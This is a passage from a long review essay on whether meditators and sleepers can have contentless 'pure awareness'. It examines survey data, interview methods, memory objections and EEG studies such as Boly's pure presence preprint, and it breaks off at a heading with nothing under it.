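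Woods and colleagues selected 135 texts by eight experts, copied out every passage about the techniques and experiences, and sorted the passages by the feature each one described. They found 65 features of the states that meditators aim for, and 51 of these appeared, at least by implication, in all three practices. Only 14 were clearly the same in all three, and most of those were absences, such as having no thoughts, perceptions, images or memories. Four clearly differed, and the descriptions of the other 47, including calm, silence and bliss, were too vague or incomplete to compare.

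Shamatha differs from TM and Stillness Meditation mainly in attention. Alan Wallace, an expert on Shamatha, writes that attention can rest on the emptiness for four hours or more without wavering. In the other two practices, experienced meditators are supposed to drift in and out of the state several times in one session.

A minority of passages describe emptier experiences. Jonathan Shear, one of the TM experts, sometimes says that nothing remains except being conscious and awake, and that even bliss is absent. Meares asks how anyone could be calm if they "were simply being". The conclusion that these experiences are "neither truly contentless nor identical" therefore fits these passages less well than most of the others. But even Shear's description includes wakefulness, which counts as content under Woods and colleagues' broad definition.

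### What their students report

*Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States* (Woods, Windt and colleagues, 2023) surveyed meditators living in Australia about what they experience in meditation, because books by teachers describe what ought to happen. The survey covered 84 people who practised Shamatha and 80 who practised Thai Forest breath meditation, both Buddhist methods, and 88 who practised Stillness Meditation. The Buddhist groups had just attended retreats of five to ten days, and the Stillness group had been attending classes.

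Woods and colleagues asked participants about their "deepest experience of stillness/silence" during the retreat, or during the past week for the Stillness group. They did not ask directly about contentless experiences, because some participants might not have known the term and others might have felt tempted to say they had had one. Participants then rated 48 kinds of content in that deepest experience from 1 (none) to 7 (very high), where 3 meant "low" and 6 meant "high".

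| Average rating | Shamatha | Thai Forest | Stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Thoughts | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.87 |
| Things around you | 2.75 | 2.96 | 2.45 |
| Your body | 2.89 | 3.03 | 2.62 |
| Silence | 5.35 | 5.81 | 5.92 |
| Mental relaxation | 5.76 | 5.85 | 6.10 |
| Calmness | 5.96 | 5.94 | 6.16 |

The typical experience was thus very calm, with a little thought and a little awareness of the body, so it was not contentless even in the weaker sense, which requires that thoughts and perceptions be absent. Because these are averages, a few people in each group may still have rated every thought and perception at 1, and a single genuine case would be enough for the counterexample argument.

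Woods and colleagues also found significant differences between the groups on 17 of the 48 items, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Thai Forest group reported more bliss and joy than the Shamatha group. The Stillness group reported being less wakeful and more absorbed than the other two, and gave higher ratings for "reaching a ground state of the mind".

That last result is odd, because the Stillness group had much less experience. Its members had meditated for an average of about 1,100 hours in their lives, compared with more than 3,000 in each of the other groups, and for only about two hours in the week in question. Perhaps Stillness Meditation produces deep experiences with less practice. Woods and colleagues also suggest that people with less practice may call an experience deep because they have little to compare it with, while someone with thousands of hours of practice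 knows how much deeper an experience can be. If so, the same rating means different things in different groups.

### What else could produce these answers

People who already believe in pure awareness are more likely to open an email about it, to say they have experienced it and to finish a 92-item questionnaire. In the MPE-92M survey, participants gave a median rating of 90 out of 100 for how important meditation was to them. The figure of 91.5 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of how common pure awareness is among meditators in general. Selection can also work the other way. Gamma and Metzinger know from correspondence that some meditators refuse to take part in such research because they think the state can't be described.

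Self-selection matters less if the aim is to find one genuine case, because that case would count however the person came to the survey. But the beliefs that lead people to volunteer may also lead them to misdescribe their experience.

The wording of the items is a more serious problem for the MPE-92M. In one item, participants are asked whether it felt as if "pure knowing" was aware of itself while they "had nothing to do with it". Many people might agree with that description after reading it, even though few would come up with it themselves. The choice of items also shapes the factors. Because Metzinger included several items about brightness and radiance, a luminosity factor was likely to appear as long as people answered them consistently. Gamma and Metzinger point out that this factor matches one of Metzinger's six constraints on MPE, and that two other factors match the constraints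 of wakefulness and epistemicity. But Metzinger drew the constraints and many of the items from the same kind of literature, so these matches are weak support for the constraints.

Meditators learn what to expect as well as how to practise. The greater bliss in the Thai Forest group could come from the technique, from more practice on retreat (39 hours, compared with about nine for the Shamatha group), or from their teachers, who talk about bliss more. Woods and colleagues consider all three explanations and can't decide between them.

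Someone who has spent a week on a retreat may also want it to have worked. To detect people who would agree to anything impressive, Woods and colleagues added three false items, such as "highly rational thinking" and "progressing into more and more complex states". Average ratings for these were low or nearly so, which is good evidence that participants read the questions and did not just agree with everything. It is weaker evidence against the influence of doctrine, because anyone who has been told that the goal is a simple state without thoughts would know to reject these two items.

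#### Calm mistaken for awareness

Josipovic has no doubt that nondual awareness is real, but he thinks people often mistake other experiences for it. These may include inner silence, peacefulness or a relaxed sense of their own boundaries. Someone with very steady attention may report the steadiness as awareness, especially when there is little else to notice. Others may reach a deep mental silence in which awareness has not recognised itself, and later conclude that it must have been pure consciousness because nothing was there. He says both participants and researchers have become "all too eager" to label experiences as nondual awareness.

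The survey results make this worry hard to dismiss. In both surveys, the highest-rated items include relaxation and peace, which people can also feel in ordinary situations, such as a warm bath. The expert texts do not always make the distinction clear either. Bob Roth, another TM expert, writes that the experience in TM can often "seem mundane", and Woods and colleagues could not tell whether he meant the goal or a stage on the way to it.

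A comparison group describing ordinary relaxation would help in interpreting these ratings. In the MPE-92M survey, the 131 people who said they had never experienced pure awareness answered only questions about themselves, so nobody knows how they would have rated an ordinary peaceful meditation on the 92 items. Woods and colleagues compared three groups of meditators, but did not include people who were just resting. If people describing a quiet half-hour on a beach gave similar ratings throughout, the questionnaires would not be distinguishing pure awareness from relaxation. Mislabelled relaxation would be a less likely explanation if their ratings were similar for calm but much lower for awareness of awareness.

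Josipovic offers a different test. He holds that nondual awareness, once it has recognised itself, cannot doubt that it is aware, so participants who are unsure whether they have experienced it have not. Researchers could use this test to exclude hesitant participants, but not to identify those who are confident but wrong. Their certainty may just be part of the experience, as Metzinger says of the feeling of knowing.

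### Does agreement between traditions rule out doctrine?

Defenders of pure awareness can reply that the reports are unlikely to come from doctrine, because people with very different doctrines describe much the same state. Metzinger notes that meditators have reported it for many centuries and in countless cultures. If teaching alone produced the descriptions, a secular Australian with anxiety and a Tibetan Buddhist should describe different states.

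This agreement is stronger evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose a report from one tradition is twice as likely if the state is real as if it is not, and the starting probability that it is real is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Reports from three independent traditions would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, giving odds of 2 to 1 and a probability of about 0.67. If the second and third traditions had copied the first, the odds would only double, to 1 to 2, and the probability would be about 0.33.

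The traditions are somewhere in between. Shamatha and Thai Forest meditation are both Buddhist. According to *Silence in Shamatha, Transcendental, and Stillness Meditation*, TM experts trace their technique to the Vedic tradition of ancient India, where Buddhists and their rivals argued about consciousness for centuries. Stillness Meditation seems the most likely to be independent, since Meares designed it as a secular treatment. But he published a book about Eastern mysticism in 1969, two years after his first book on the method, so he may have known the teachings of other traditions.

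Individual meditators are not independent either. More than half of participants in the MPE-92M survey practised at least two techniques, and some practised five or more. Many of the 46 per cent who called themselves spiritual but not religious probably learned from teachers or books with Buddhist or Hindu roots.

The choice of items creates further agreement. For their 2023 survey, Woods and colleagues chose kinds of content that the texts treat as present in all three practices or absent in all three. They left out luminosity and stability of attention, which are prominent in texts on Shamatha but not in the others, because many participants might have found them confusing. This was sensible, but it removed two of the items most likely to show a difference, so the three groups' similar answers on many of the remaining items were partly a result of the selection.

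Answers that differed from what participants had learned are better evidence that they were not just repeating doctrine. According to the texts, meditators in the goal state do not know that they are in it until they come out. Yet participants in the Shamatha and Thai Forest groups gave fairly high ratings for being aware, at the time, that they were having the experience. The Stillness group reported only moderate wakefulness, although their texts describe a heightened form of it.

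These departures make the reports more credible as honest descriptions, but suggest that the typical participant had not reached the state the texts describe. Even perfect agreement between independent traditions would not rule out mislabelling. Meditators everywhere sit still in quiet places and try to relax, which could produce similar feelings of calm whatever their teachers had told them.

### What the remaining content means for the theories

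If calm, silence or wakefulness is usually present, these reports pose little threat to most of the theories. Millière and colleagues note that some philosophers reject pure consciousness because nobody can be conscious without being conscious of something, but a person who feels deeply calm may well be conscious of that calm. Calm might represent the state of the body, and could then fill the role in GNWT, higher-order theory and representationalism that alertness would otherwise have to fill. IIT requires experience to have structure, which its supporters can find in the many qualities that participants told apart.

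Participants in the 2023 survey typically remained slightly aware of their bodies and surroundings, so finding some sensory feedback in their brains would not count against recurrent processing theory.

The ubiquity thesis is easier to refute, because an experience without self-awareness would be a counterexample whatever else it contained. But some Shamatha and Thai Forest participants knew at the time that they were having the experience. They may have been aware of themselves as having it, and if so, their experiences are not counterexamples.

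Differences between the practices, if they are real, weaken the isolation argument, since meditators who reach different states can't all have found the single simplest one. They also raise a problem for Metzinger's proposal that pure awareness represents tonic alertness. He treats wakefulness as central to MPE, but the Stillness group reported the least wakefulness and gave the highest ratings for reaching a ground state of the mind. He could say that these participants were pleasantly drowsy and had not reached MPE. Or they may have been as alert as everyone else but rated their wakefulness low because, as Woods and colleagues suggest, people normally associate being awake with perceiving things. Measuring alertness during the meditation, instead of asking about it days later, would help distinguish these explanations.

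## Interviews, sleep reports and the problem of memory

A meditator who gives "thoughts" a low rating may have had faint thoughts throughout a sitting, or several busy minutes followed by complete silence. Only the silence would be a candidate for MPE, and the rating does not show which it was. An interviewer can ask, but the meditator will have to answer from memory and may remember very little of a state that had almost no content.

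### How a micro-phenomenological interview works

The French researcher Claire Petitmengin developed the *micro-phenomenological interview* to get a detailed description of one short experience. The interviewee first chooses a single episode, such as last Tuesday's sitting, because people who talk about their meditation in general tend to describe what usually happens, or what their teacher says should happen.

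The interviewer then leads the person back to the episode by asking where they were sitting, how the light fell and what they could hear. Once the scene is vivid, the interviewer asks how the experience unfolded, using questions that don't suggest what it contained. An interviewer might ask the meditator who heard the knock what happened just before it, and what happened before that, but not whether awareness felt bright. If the person starts to explain or evaluate the experience, the interviewer steers them back to describing it. The interviewer also repeats the account so that the person can correct it, then goes through the episode again in finer detail.

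The most useful question an interviewer can ask in research on MPE is probably "How did you know?" A meditator who reports silence might answer that they noticed a stillness at the time, or that they can't remember hearing anything. The first answer describes an experience, while the second is an inference from a gap in memory. On a questionnaire, the meditator could rate silence at 90 out of 100 in either case.

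The method therefore deals with several weaknesses of questionnaires. Participants do not read phrases like "pure knowing" before they answer, they can't blend several sittings into one, and they can say in what order things happened. But they still use vocabulary they learned from teachers. Josipovic warns that even in careful interviews like these, some people report what they perceived and leave out subtler kinds of knowing. Someone who is asked "How did you know?" five times may also supply a detail just to have an answer, and a vividly imagined detail can feel like a remembered one.

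### Objectless experiences during sleep

People who report awareness in dreamless sleep are hard to find, and much of the older literature relies on anecdotes. In *Objectless sleep experiences*, Alcaraz Sánchez (2023) tried to collect reports more systematically, using an online survey followed by interviews. She was looking for any conscious experience during sleep that seems to have no object.

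She built the survey around six markers, features drawn from earlier descriptions of such states. She also asked about meditation, recreational drugs and lucid dreaming (knowing that one is dreaming) to see whether any of these were associated with the stronger markers. A further question was whether the reports were related to *white dreams*, in which people wake up sure that they have been dreaming but can't say what about.

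White dreams are an obvious confound. A person may have dreamed of a crowded railway station, forgotten all of it, and kept only the impression of having been conscious. On waking, people can easily confuse "I remember nothing" with "I remember that there was nothing", and only the second is a report of an objectless experience.

In the interview study, Alcaraz Sánchez conducted half of the interviews and her colleague Ema Demšar conducted the other half. Two other researchers coded the categories independently. Independent coding guards against an interviewer finding a pattern that others can't see in the transcripts, but it can't show whether the sleepers remembered correctly.

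The analysis identified a phase common to the accounts and traced the order of events around it. Visual and other sensory experience was largely missing from this phase. Some people still identified faintly with an aspect of the experience, while others described little more than a feeling of being aware. People also described where they seemed to be, how attention felt, and sensations outside the usual senses. Alcaraz Sánchez concludes that such states may seem empty to the sleeper but still have some representational content.

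That conclusion matters for Windt's proposal that experience in dreamless sleep would include no sense of being somewhere. Under this proposal, a sleeper who still feels they are floating somewhere in the dark is having a sparse dream. The reports of bare awareness fit the proposal better. Both studies rely on recollections, so neither can establish what stage of sleep anyone was in. Alcaraz Sánchez had planned an experiment, but the pandemic halted it.

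#### Comparing minimal states

People describe something like this emptiness in many settings, including deep hypnosis, sensory isolation and long polar expeditions in fog or snow. Alcaraz Sánchez proposes a framework for comparing such states along five dimensions, which she developed further in 2024. The examples in the last column stop short of the minimal or extreme end.

| Dimension | Range | An example that stops short |
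|---|---|---|
| Richness | From complex to minimal content | A dark void in which the sleeper feels movement |
| Embodiment | From a strong sense of one's body to no sense of self | A dream of being a speck of light |
| Temporal passage | From time that matches the clock to apparent timelessness | A session of sensory isolation that seems too short |
| Absorption | From diffuse attention to obliviousness of everything else | A daydream so gripping that the room disappears |
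| Self-revelation | From insight to a feeling of transcendence | A dream that seems to reveal something about the dreamer |

The framework makes vague claims of similarity easier to test. Tibetan Buddhists describe *clear light sleep* as a state of pure awareness without dreams, and some people equate it with deep meditation or with the void that can remain when a lucid dream dissolves. If these are the same kind of experience, reports of them should be roughly similar on all five dimensions. The comparisons are mostly hypothetical so far because there are few first-hand reports of clear light sleep.

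Agreement on all five would not solve the white-dream problem. Researchers have to judge how rich an experience was from what the person recalls, so a rich dream that someone has forgotten and a truly empty state could be placed at the same point.

### A meditator who says he has no memory of the state

In *The Phenomenology of “Pure” Consciousness as Reported by an Experienced Meditator* (Costines, Borghardt and Wittmann, 2021), Tilmann Lhündrup Borghardt, who says he has been in such a state many times, addresses the question of memory. Borghardt is a Buddhist lama and trained doctor who had meditated for more than 50,000 hours by 2014. The philosopher Cyril Costines and the cognitive neuroscientist Marc Wittmann visited him in the Black Forest in July 2018. The paper is best read as a case report about one highly unusual person, who is also one of its authors.

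Borghardt had earlier meditated in a brain scanner. The electrodes hurt, and the machine was very loud. He says that after the last instruction his mind seemed to disengage, and he neither heard the scanner nor felt the pain. When the researchers took him out, he assumed that about a minute had passed, but it had been 10 to 15 minutes. On scales from 1 to 10, he rated his mental content and his experience of his body, time and space during rest at 8 to 9. For the half-hour of meditation, he rated sensory perceptions, images and bodily awareness at 2, and time and space at 1.

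Borghardt mentions the lost time, how refreshed he felt, and his certainty that he had not slept to explain how he knew that he had been in a state of pure awareness. He agrees with Costines that this is a conclusion. The evidence for it is rather weak. People also feel refreshed and misjudge the time after a nap, so neither observation favours pure awareness over sleep. The EEG showed no typical signs of sleep, which counts against a nap but not against every kind of lapse in consciousness.

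He is even more cautious about his first experience of the kind, which he had at about thirty during a long retreat. His breathing seemed to stop. Then he gradually perceived his body and the room again, and his breath returned. "But I cannot tell you anything about the time before that," he says. He does not remember the state the way he remembers an ordinary event. He still insists that it was an experience, because it changed him permanently and took away his fear of not existing, and he thinks nobody can be transformed without an experience.

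This last step is doubtful, because a head injury can change someone's personality even if they didn't experience the impact. Borghardt's fear could also have disappeared because of what he experienced on the way back or what he came to believe had happened.

#### The afterglow

Costines and colleagues distinguish *absolute emptiness*, in which there is nothing it is like to be in the state, from *minimal emptiness*, which has at least one felt quality, such as luminosity. They suggest that Borghardt can report only the transition from the first to the second. During this transition, luminosity appears as a brief afterglow, from which the meditator concludes that a state of pure consciousness came before.

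Absolute emptiness is not an experience, though, so only minimal emptiness could be the simplest form of experience. The afterglow might also be a poor guide to what came before it. Costines and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a brain cut off from sensory input hallucinates the luminosity. They compare it with the *Ganzfeld*, a uniform field of light or sound in which people may see luminous fog and sometimes feel blind for a while.

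Borghardt's account is also not entirely consistent. He says he has no ordinary memory of the state, yet earlier in the conversation he describes it at length as clear, alive and vibrating. He also says he remembers being awake the whole time in the scanner. These descriptions may come from the transitions, from other occasions or from his training. If he does remember being awake, the state had some content and left a trace in memory. That would fit Metzinger's view that pure awareness represents alertness.

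The conversation was not a micro-phenomenological interview, and parts of it show why the rules of such an interview are useful. Costines proposed that experience is possible "in transition and only in transition", and Borghardt repeated the phrase. But Borghardt did not simply agree with his visitors. He told them that the state they wanted to study was "fairly uninteresting", and he volunteered that he had twice mistaken another deep absorption for awakening until his teachers corrected him. In that absorption, his sense of self had spread until it seemed to be one with everything, so he no longer noticed it. If he had reported awakening at the time, he would have been sincere but, by his own later judgement, wrong.

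### The memory problem

Borghardt's difficulty is not peculiar to him. It follows from a general argument:

1. A report of a past state rests either on a memory of the state or on an inference about it.
2. A memory of a state requires that the brain encoded something about it at the time.
3. A state without self, time or content leaves nothing to encode.
4. Therefore, a report of such a state rests on an inference, for example from a gap between two remembered moments.

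If the report is an inference, it may still be true, and the person may have been conscious, but it is not testimony about an experience. The person would have only the evidence available to anyone who knew about the gap, plus some facts about how they felt afterwards. The Nyāya philosophers thought that everyone who wakes from dreamless sleep makes an inference about it.

The philosophers Sascha Fink and Tobias Schlicht, cited by Josipovic, ask how anyone could report pure awareness if memory and the self were absent. According to Srinivasan, Metzinger has also asked how someone with no sense of time could remember when such a state began or how long it lasted.

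Premise 3 is the weakest. It applies fully only to a state that lacks everything, and most of the reports describe something, such as calm, a sense of presence, or a feeling of being awake. Any of these could leave a memory trace. But memory is least useful for the emptiest experiences, which would challenge the most theories at once. A report that only the self was missing is much less open to this objection, because the person could still remember the sights and sounds.

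#### Can someone remember an experience without a self?

Some philosophers think that no one can coherently report a selfless experience. A person who says "I had an experience without any sense of self" remembers the experience as their own, and they argue that this is possible only if the person was aware of themselves when it happened. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti made an early form of this argument, and Metzinger once called such reports a "performative self-contradiction".

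In *Selfless Memories*, Millière and Newen (2022) reject the assumption behind it, that a person can accurately recall an experience as their own only if they were self-conscious when they had it.

Part of their answer concerns the word "I". Suppose Mary says, "When I was meditating, I was no longer conscious of myself." She isn't contradicting herself, because she existed and had the experience but lacked a sense of self. *The varieties of selflessness* (Millière, 2020) defines a sense of self as requiring self-consciousness that contributes to what the experience is like. Mary can now use "I" to refer to the person who was meditating, even if she couldn't have used it at the time.

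The rest of their answer relies on the view, which many psychologists now hold, that people partly construct their memories of past events. On the model that Millière and Newen adopt, a cue first brings back the gist of an episode from a stored trace. General knowledge then fills this out into a full scene, which the person reports. The information that the episode happened to *me* can enter at this second step, even if the stored gist did not contain it.

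They support this with the case of R.B., who could still recall past events and his own part in them after a head injury. He knew that the events had happened to him, but they felt as though they had happened to someone else. A person can therefore remember an event without feeling that it happened to them. The process that usually adds this feeling had apparently failed in R.B. In someone who remembers a selfless experience, it would have worked normally and added the feeling to the memory of an episode that had no self in it.

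Millière and Newen show that reports of selfless experiences need not contradict themselves. They argue that if such experiences occur, people could remember them accurately. Their argument helps much less in deciding whether a given report is accurate. The stored gist of an episode is sparse, so it may lack a sense of self because the experience lacked one, or because the sense of self was faint and the brain did not store it. People would sincerely give the same report in either case. If recall can add a self to a memory, it may also add or alter other things, including the sense that something was missing.

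Their main examples are people on psychedelic drugs and people with severe depersonalisation, a disorder in which the sense of self fades or disappears. Some of those people still perceived their surroundings, so their memories had plenty of gist. The model does not explain what the gist of a contentless experience would be.

#### Replies that keep some form of memory

Josipovic thinks the memory problem rests on a misunderstanding. In his view, nondual awareness is present in every experience and is independent of working and long-term memory. It neither consists of memories nor interferes with them, so both kinds of memory can keep working while it is present. A person washing the dishes in nondual awareness can later remember the dishes and how the experience felt.

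This works well for that person, but it is less convincing for pure awareness, which has no objects like the dishes to remember. Even a functioning memory needs something to store, and Josipovic denies that awareness has to be represented in working memory to be present. He would have to explain how a state without mental representations leaves a trace from which the person later forms one. He does allow that awareness has a short memory of its own, a kind of resonance that people experience as an ongoing present, but it is not clear that this would last until an interview.

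Thompson's answer, as Srinivasan describes it, also relies on a short-lived memory. Edmund Husserl thought that the present moment includes a *retention* of what has just passed, as the previous note of a melody affects how we hear the next. A sleeper who has just woken might still retain the blank that came just before and notice that it had no self and no object. The report would then be more than an inference, but retention would cover only the last moments before waking. A person who described the whole night, or Borghardt's quarter of an hour in the scanner, would be extrapolating from those moments.

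Borghardt himself suggests that the experience took place on levels that reflective memory can't reach, but still left a sense of familiarity. Psychologists make a similar distinction between *declarative* memories, which people can consciously recall and put into words, and *non-declarative* memories, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, which are difficult or impossible to recall in this way. A meditator might well become more familiar with a state without being able to recall it. But a non-declarative memory can't supply the description in the report. Nor does it show that the state was conscious, because people can acquire non-declarative memories of things they did not consciously notice.

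### Telling recall from reconstruction

Researchers could reduce the role of memory by interrupting meditators with a tone at random moments, or waking sleepers without warning, and asking what they were experiencing just before. Participants would then be describing an experience from seconds earlier, perhaps one still in retention, and would not have chosen it because it was impressive. Researchers would also learn how often people report something other than minimal phenomenal experience.

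Rare states make this laborious. If pure awareness fills a proportion *p* of meditation time, and the prompts are independent, the probability that *n* prompts all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.02 and 100 prompts, the probability of missing the state altogether is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about one study in eight. A researcher would need 149 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of sampling it at least once. Meditators who expect a tone may also start listening for it, which would keep them out of the state. The report still comes after the tone, when thought has returned, so someone who was briefly unconscious might judge that they had been aware, but of nothing.

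Random prompts would be more informative if some participants answered at once and others after an hour, with no conversation about the experience in between. If the immediate answers were mostly "I don't know" and the later ones mostly "pure awareness", that would be good evidence that the later answers were reconstructed. Similar answers at both delays would fit recall better, although someone could also draw a mistaken conclusion straight away and repeat it an hour later.

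Eye signals arranged before sleep would help with timing. Lucid dreamers can move their eyes from side to side in an agreed pattern, because the paralysis that accompanies most vivid dreaming spares the eyes. The recording then shows when they were conscious, so the researcher need not rely on their sense of time after waking. A sleeper could use one pattern when the content of a dream disappears and another when content returns.

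Giving the signal requires the sleeper to remember an instruction, recognise that the moment has come and decide to act, which would end a state without thought or a sense of self. Borghardt says that beginners who find themselves aware in deep sleep are astonished and ask themselves what is going on, and that this astonishment is enough to end the nondual state. The signals could therefore mark when the sleeper entered and left the state, but researchers would still have to rely on the sleeper's later report to judge whether they were conscious in between.

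## Brain recordings during reported pure awareness

A meditator's memory of pure awareness may be poor, but an EEG recorded at the time does not depend on it. The recording can show what the brain was doing during the minutes the meditator later describes as empty, though not whether the meditator was conscious. Theories of consciousness differ on what the brain should be doing in those minutes. Most surprisingly, supporters of IIT think the cortex may be almost silent during a vivid experience, provided its neurons could still respond.

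### The pure presence study

The neurologist Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, tested this idea with her colleagues in the 2024 preprint *Neural correlates of pure presence*. *Pure presence* is their name for vivid experience without perceptual objects, thoughts or self. According to the project's web page, Tiny Blue Dot's *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, the team expected most neurons that support consciousness to be "inactive or firing at low background levels" in this state.

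The participants were long-term meditators from two Buddhist traditions, Zen and Vajrayana (a tantric form practised mainly in Tibet and neighbouring regions). Few people can reach pure presence reliably, and doing so is harder in an MRI scanner, so the researchers used 256-electrode EEG to record meditators on closed retreats.

In the editorial *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, Boly (2026) explains that nobody can signal pure presence while it is happening, so participants report it afterwards. A button press would probably end the state, as would a sleeper's eye signal. Without a signal, researchers can't tell exactly when the state started or ended, and some of the time counted as pure presence may have been ordinary calm. Random mistakes of this kind usually make a real difference look smaller. It would be more serious if the meditators all made the same mistake of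 calling every very quiet period pure presence, because the researchers would then have compared only a quiet mind with a busy one.

They compared pure presence with a long list of other conditions, which are useful for different reasons.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Mind-wandering during meditation | Effects of posture, the retreat or the person |
| Watching a film | Little by itself, because so much differs |
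| Imagining the same film again | That the result depends only on input from the senses |
| Active thinking | That any inward-looking state would give the result |
| Open presence, a meditation without a chosen object | That any practised meditation would give it |
| Resting with eyes open or closed | That sitting quietly is enough |
| Dreamless sleep | That the cortex was asleep |

In both traditions, gamma power was lower during pure presence than during mind-wandering. It was also lower than in the other waking conditions, most consistently at the back of the head. Delta power, the strength of slow waves below about 4 cycles a second, also fell and was lower than in dreamless sleep.

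Delta waves are large in deep sleep because many cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together. Almost anyone awake has less delta activity than someone in deep sleep, so the comparison with sleep is a weak test. The drop in delta relative to the waking conditions is better evidence that the meditators had not dozed off.

### From low gamma to a silent cortex

To get from these results to IIT's claim, one needs an argument like this:

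1. During pure presence, gamma power fell.
2. Gamma power fell because cortical neurons were firing less.
3. They were firing so little that the cortex was nearly silent.
4. The meditators were vividly conscious at the time.
5. Therefore, a nearly silent cortex can support vivid consciousness.

Premise 2 is plausible, since local cortical activity often goes with raised gamma. But an electrode on the scalp picks up the summed activity of a large area, and the sum depends on timing as well as on strength. Suppose an electrode picks up *N* small sources that each have a power of 1, and that the average correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. The total power is then

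*P* = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*.

With 10,000 sources and a correlation of 0.02, the total is about 2.01 million. If the correlation drops to 0.01, the total drops to about 1.01 million, so the recorded power roughly halves even though every source is as active as before. A fall in gamma power could therefore mean that neurons fired less, that they fired less synchronously, or both.

Premise 3 requires a much larger inference. The study found that gamma was lower than in other conditions, but this doesn't establish that it was close to zero. To show that most neurons were firing at background levels, researchers would need to record from the neurons themselves, for example in a patient who already has electrodes inside the skull and can reach the state. Such a patient would be very hard to find.

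The only evidence for premise 4 is the meditators' reports. Gamma power alone can't show whether the meditators were having an experience because, as Boly points out, it also rises across wide areas during some epileptic seizures in which people are unconscious.

### Does the result favour IIT?

If the cortex really was much quieter, supporters of most other theories could have expected that too. When someone's mind wanders, the brain has to produce a stream of images, words and plans. On GNWT, each new thought sets off another ignition, so a long spell of unchanging alertness should involve fewer ignitions. Higher-order theorists would expect quiet sensory areas, as would recurrent processing theorists if the meditators weren't perceiving anything. Sandved-Smith's model implies that the brain uses less energy. Millière and colleagues suggest describing states of pure consciousness as deep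 absorption with extreme sensory gating, which would tend to quieten the back of the brain, where the main visual areas are.

A result supports a theory only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Suppose someone thinks IIT has a 25 per cent chance of being true, and that low gamma was 90 per cent likely if IIT is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false. Observing low gamma should raise their confidence in IIT only to about 27 per cent. If low gamma had been 30 per cent likely under the other theories, their confidence should have risen to 50 per cent.

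The theories disagree more about how far brain activity can fall, and where. GNWT requires some prefrontal neurons to keep representing something, such as alertness, so near silence throughout the prefrontal cortex during a vivid experience would be a serious problem for the theory. Since the fall in gamma was most consistent at the back of the head, GNWT's supporters can still argue that a small broadcast continued at the front. IIT's supporters place the main basis of consciousness towards the back, so the fall was most consistent in the region most relevant to their theory. But activity there should also be lower when a person has nothing to look at.

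Boly and colleagues predicted lower gamma, so higher gamma would have contradicted their prediction. It would have been only weak evidence against IIT, though, because the theory allows a quiet cortex but does not require one.

A brief, uniform response to a magnetic pulse would have been much more awkward for IIT. Researchers measure the response's complexity with the *perturbational complexity index*. According to Boly, the index is high in roughly 95 per cent of brain-injured patients whose behaviour shows that they are minimally conscious. If meditators who described vivid presence had a low index, IIT's supporters would have to reject either the reports or a measure they regard as one of the theory's successes. The pure presence result comes from ongoing brain activity, so it does not test IIT's prediction that the index would be high.

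*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) comes a little closer to testing whether the cortex stays responsive. In this preprint, ten experienced practitioners on a ten-day retreat alternated between ordinary mindfulness of breathing and the *jhānas*, a series of deep absorptions in Buddhist meditation. They reported that their senses faded markedly in jhāna, but the brain's automatic response to an unexpected sound (the mismatch negativity) was larger than during mindfulness. This fits the idea of a responsive cortex, although a sound has to pass through the ears and the auditory pathway, whereas a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex directly. The result also shows that a meditator can report that sounds have faded while the brain is still analysing them, so such a report is not enough to infer that sensory processing has stopped.

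### Thoughtless emptiness

Ten years before the pure presence preprint, Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues studied a similar state in a much less demanding way in *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation* (2014). They recorded 50 people with 64 electrodes, mostly in participants' homes or in rooms normally used for meditation. Eight had never meditated. The main analysis covered 30 experienced meditators who averaged almost 6,500 hours of practice.

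Each participant first spent five minutes resting with eyes open, five resting with eyes closed, and five reading silently. After a short break, they meditated for 20 to 30 minutes in their own way. They then did four two-minute tasks with eyes closed. In one, they tried to keep the mind empty of all thought. In the others, they stayed alert to where they were at each moment, attended to a spot on the forehead, or imagined and then just felt an "energy stream" running through the body to the earth and the sky.

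| Emptiness compared with | Slow waves (delta, theta) | Alpha and beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting, eyes closed | Lower | Beta partly lower | No general drop, and higher near the right temple |
| Alertness to the present | No general difference | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| Attention to the forehead | No general difference | Little difference | Lower in central and parietal areas |
| The energy stream | No difference | No difference | No difference |

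The drop in slow waves compared with rest was large (*t* = 6.0 for delta), and Hinterberger and colleagues reasonably take it as a sign that the meditators were not falling asleep. They conclude that people can be clearly conscious with reduced processing and perhaps without content.

The comparison with the energy stream makes the second part of that conclusion doubtful. Participants in that task were supposed to begin by visualising something quite elaborate. If the EEG looks the same for this as for emptiness, it doesn't show that content is absent. Hinterberger and colleagues suggest instead that a sense of nothingness resembles a sense of extending endlessly in all directions. That could be true, but there are more mundane explanations. Two minutes may have been too short to reach either state, given that participants in the pure presence study needed a retreat, or people may have slipped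 back into whatever they usually do after half an hour of meditation.

During emptiness, gamma was lower than in tasks that required attention, but it showed no general drop compared with simple rest. Pure presence did bring a general drop compared with rest. Hinterberger and colleagues acknowledge that gamma may have been lower in emptiness than in the forehead task because that task raised gamma, as concentrating often does.

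The order of the conditions is another problem. Every participant rested first and attempted emptiness only after a long meditation. Slow waves could have fallen because of the long meditation or because people had settled down. Hinterberger and colleagues say that a second period of rest at the end would have helped.

They also compared the 17 most experienced participants, who had practised for about 9,700 hours on average, with the 17 least experienced, who averaged 111 hours. Only the experienced group showed significant differences between conditions after correction for multiple tests. Perhaps only they could do the task, but the differences may also have been similar in size in both groups and significant in only one. Across all 50 participants, the correlations between experience and brain activity were mostly weak.

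### Studies that found more gamma

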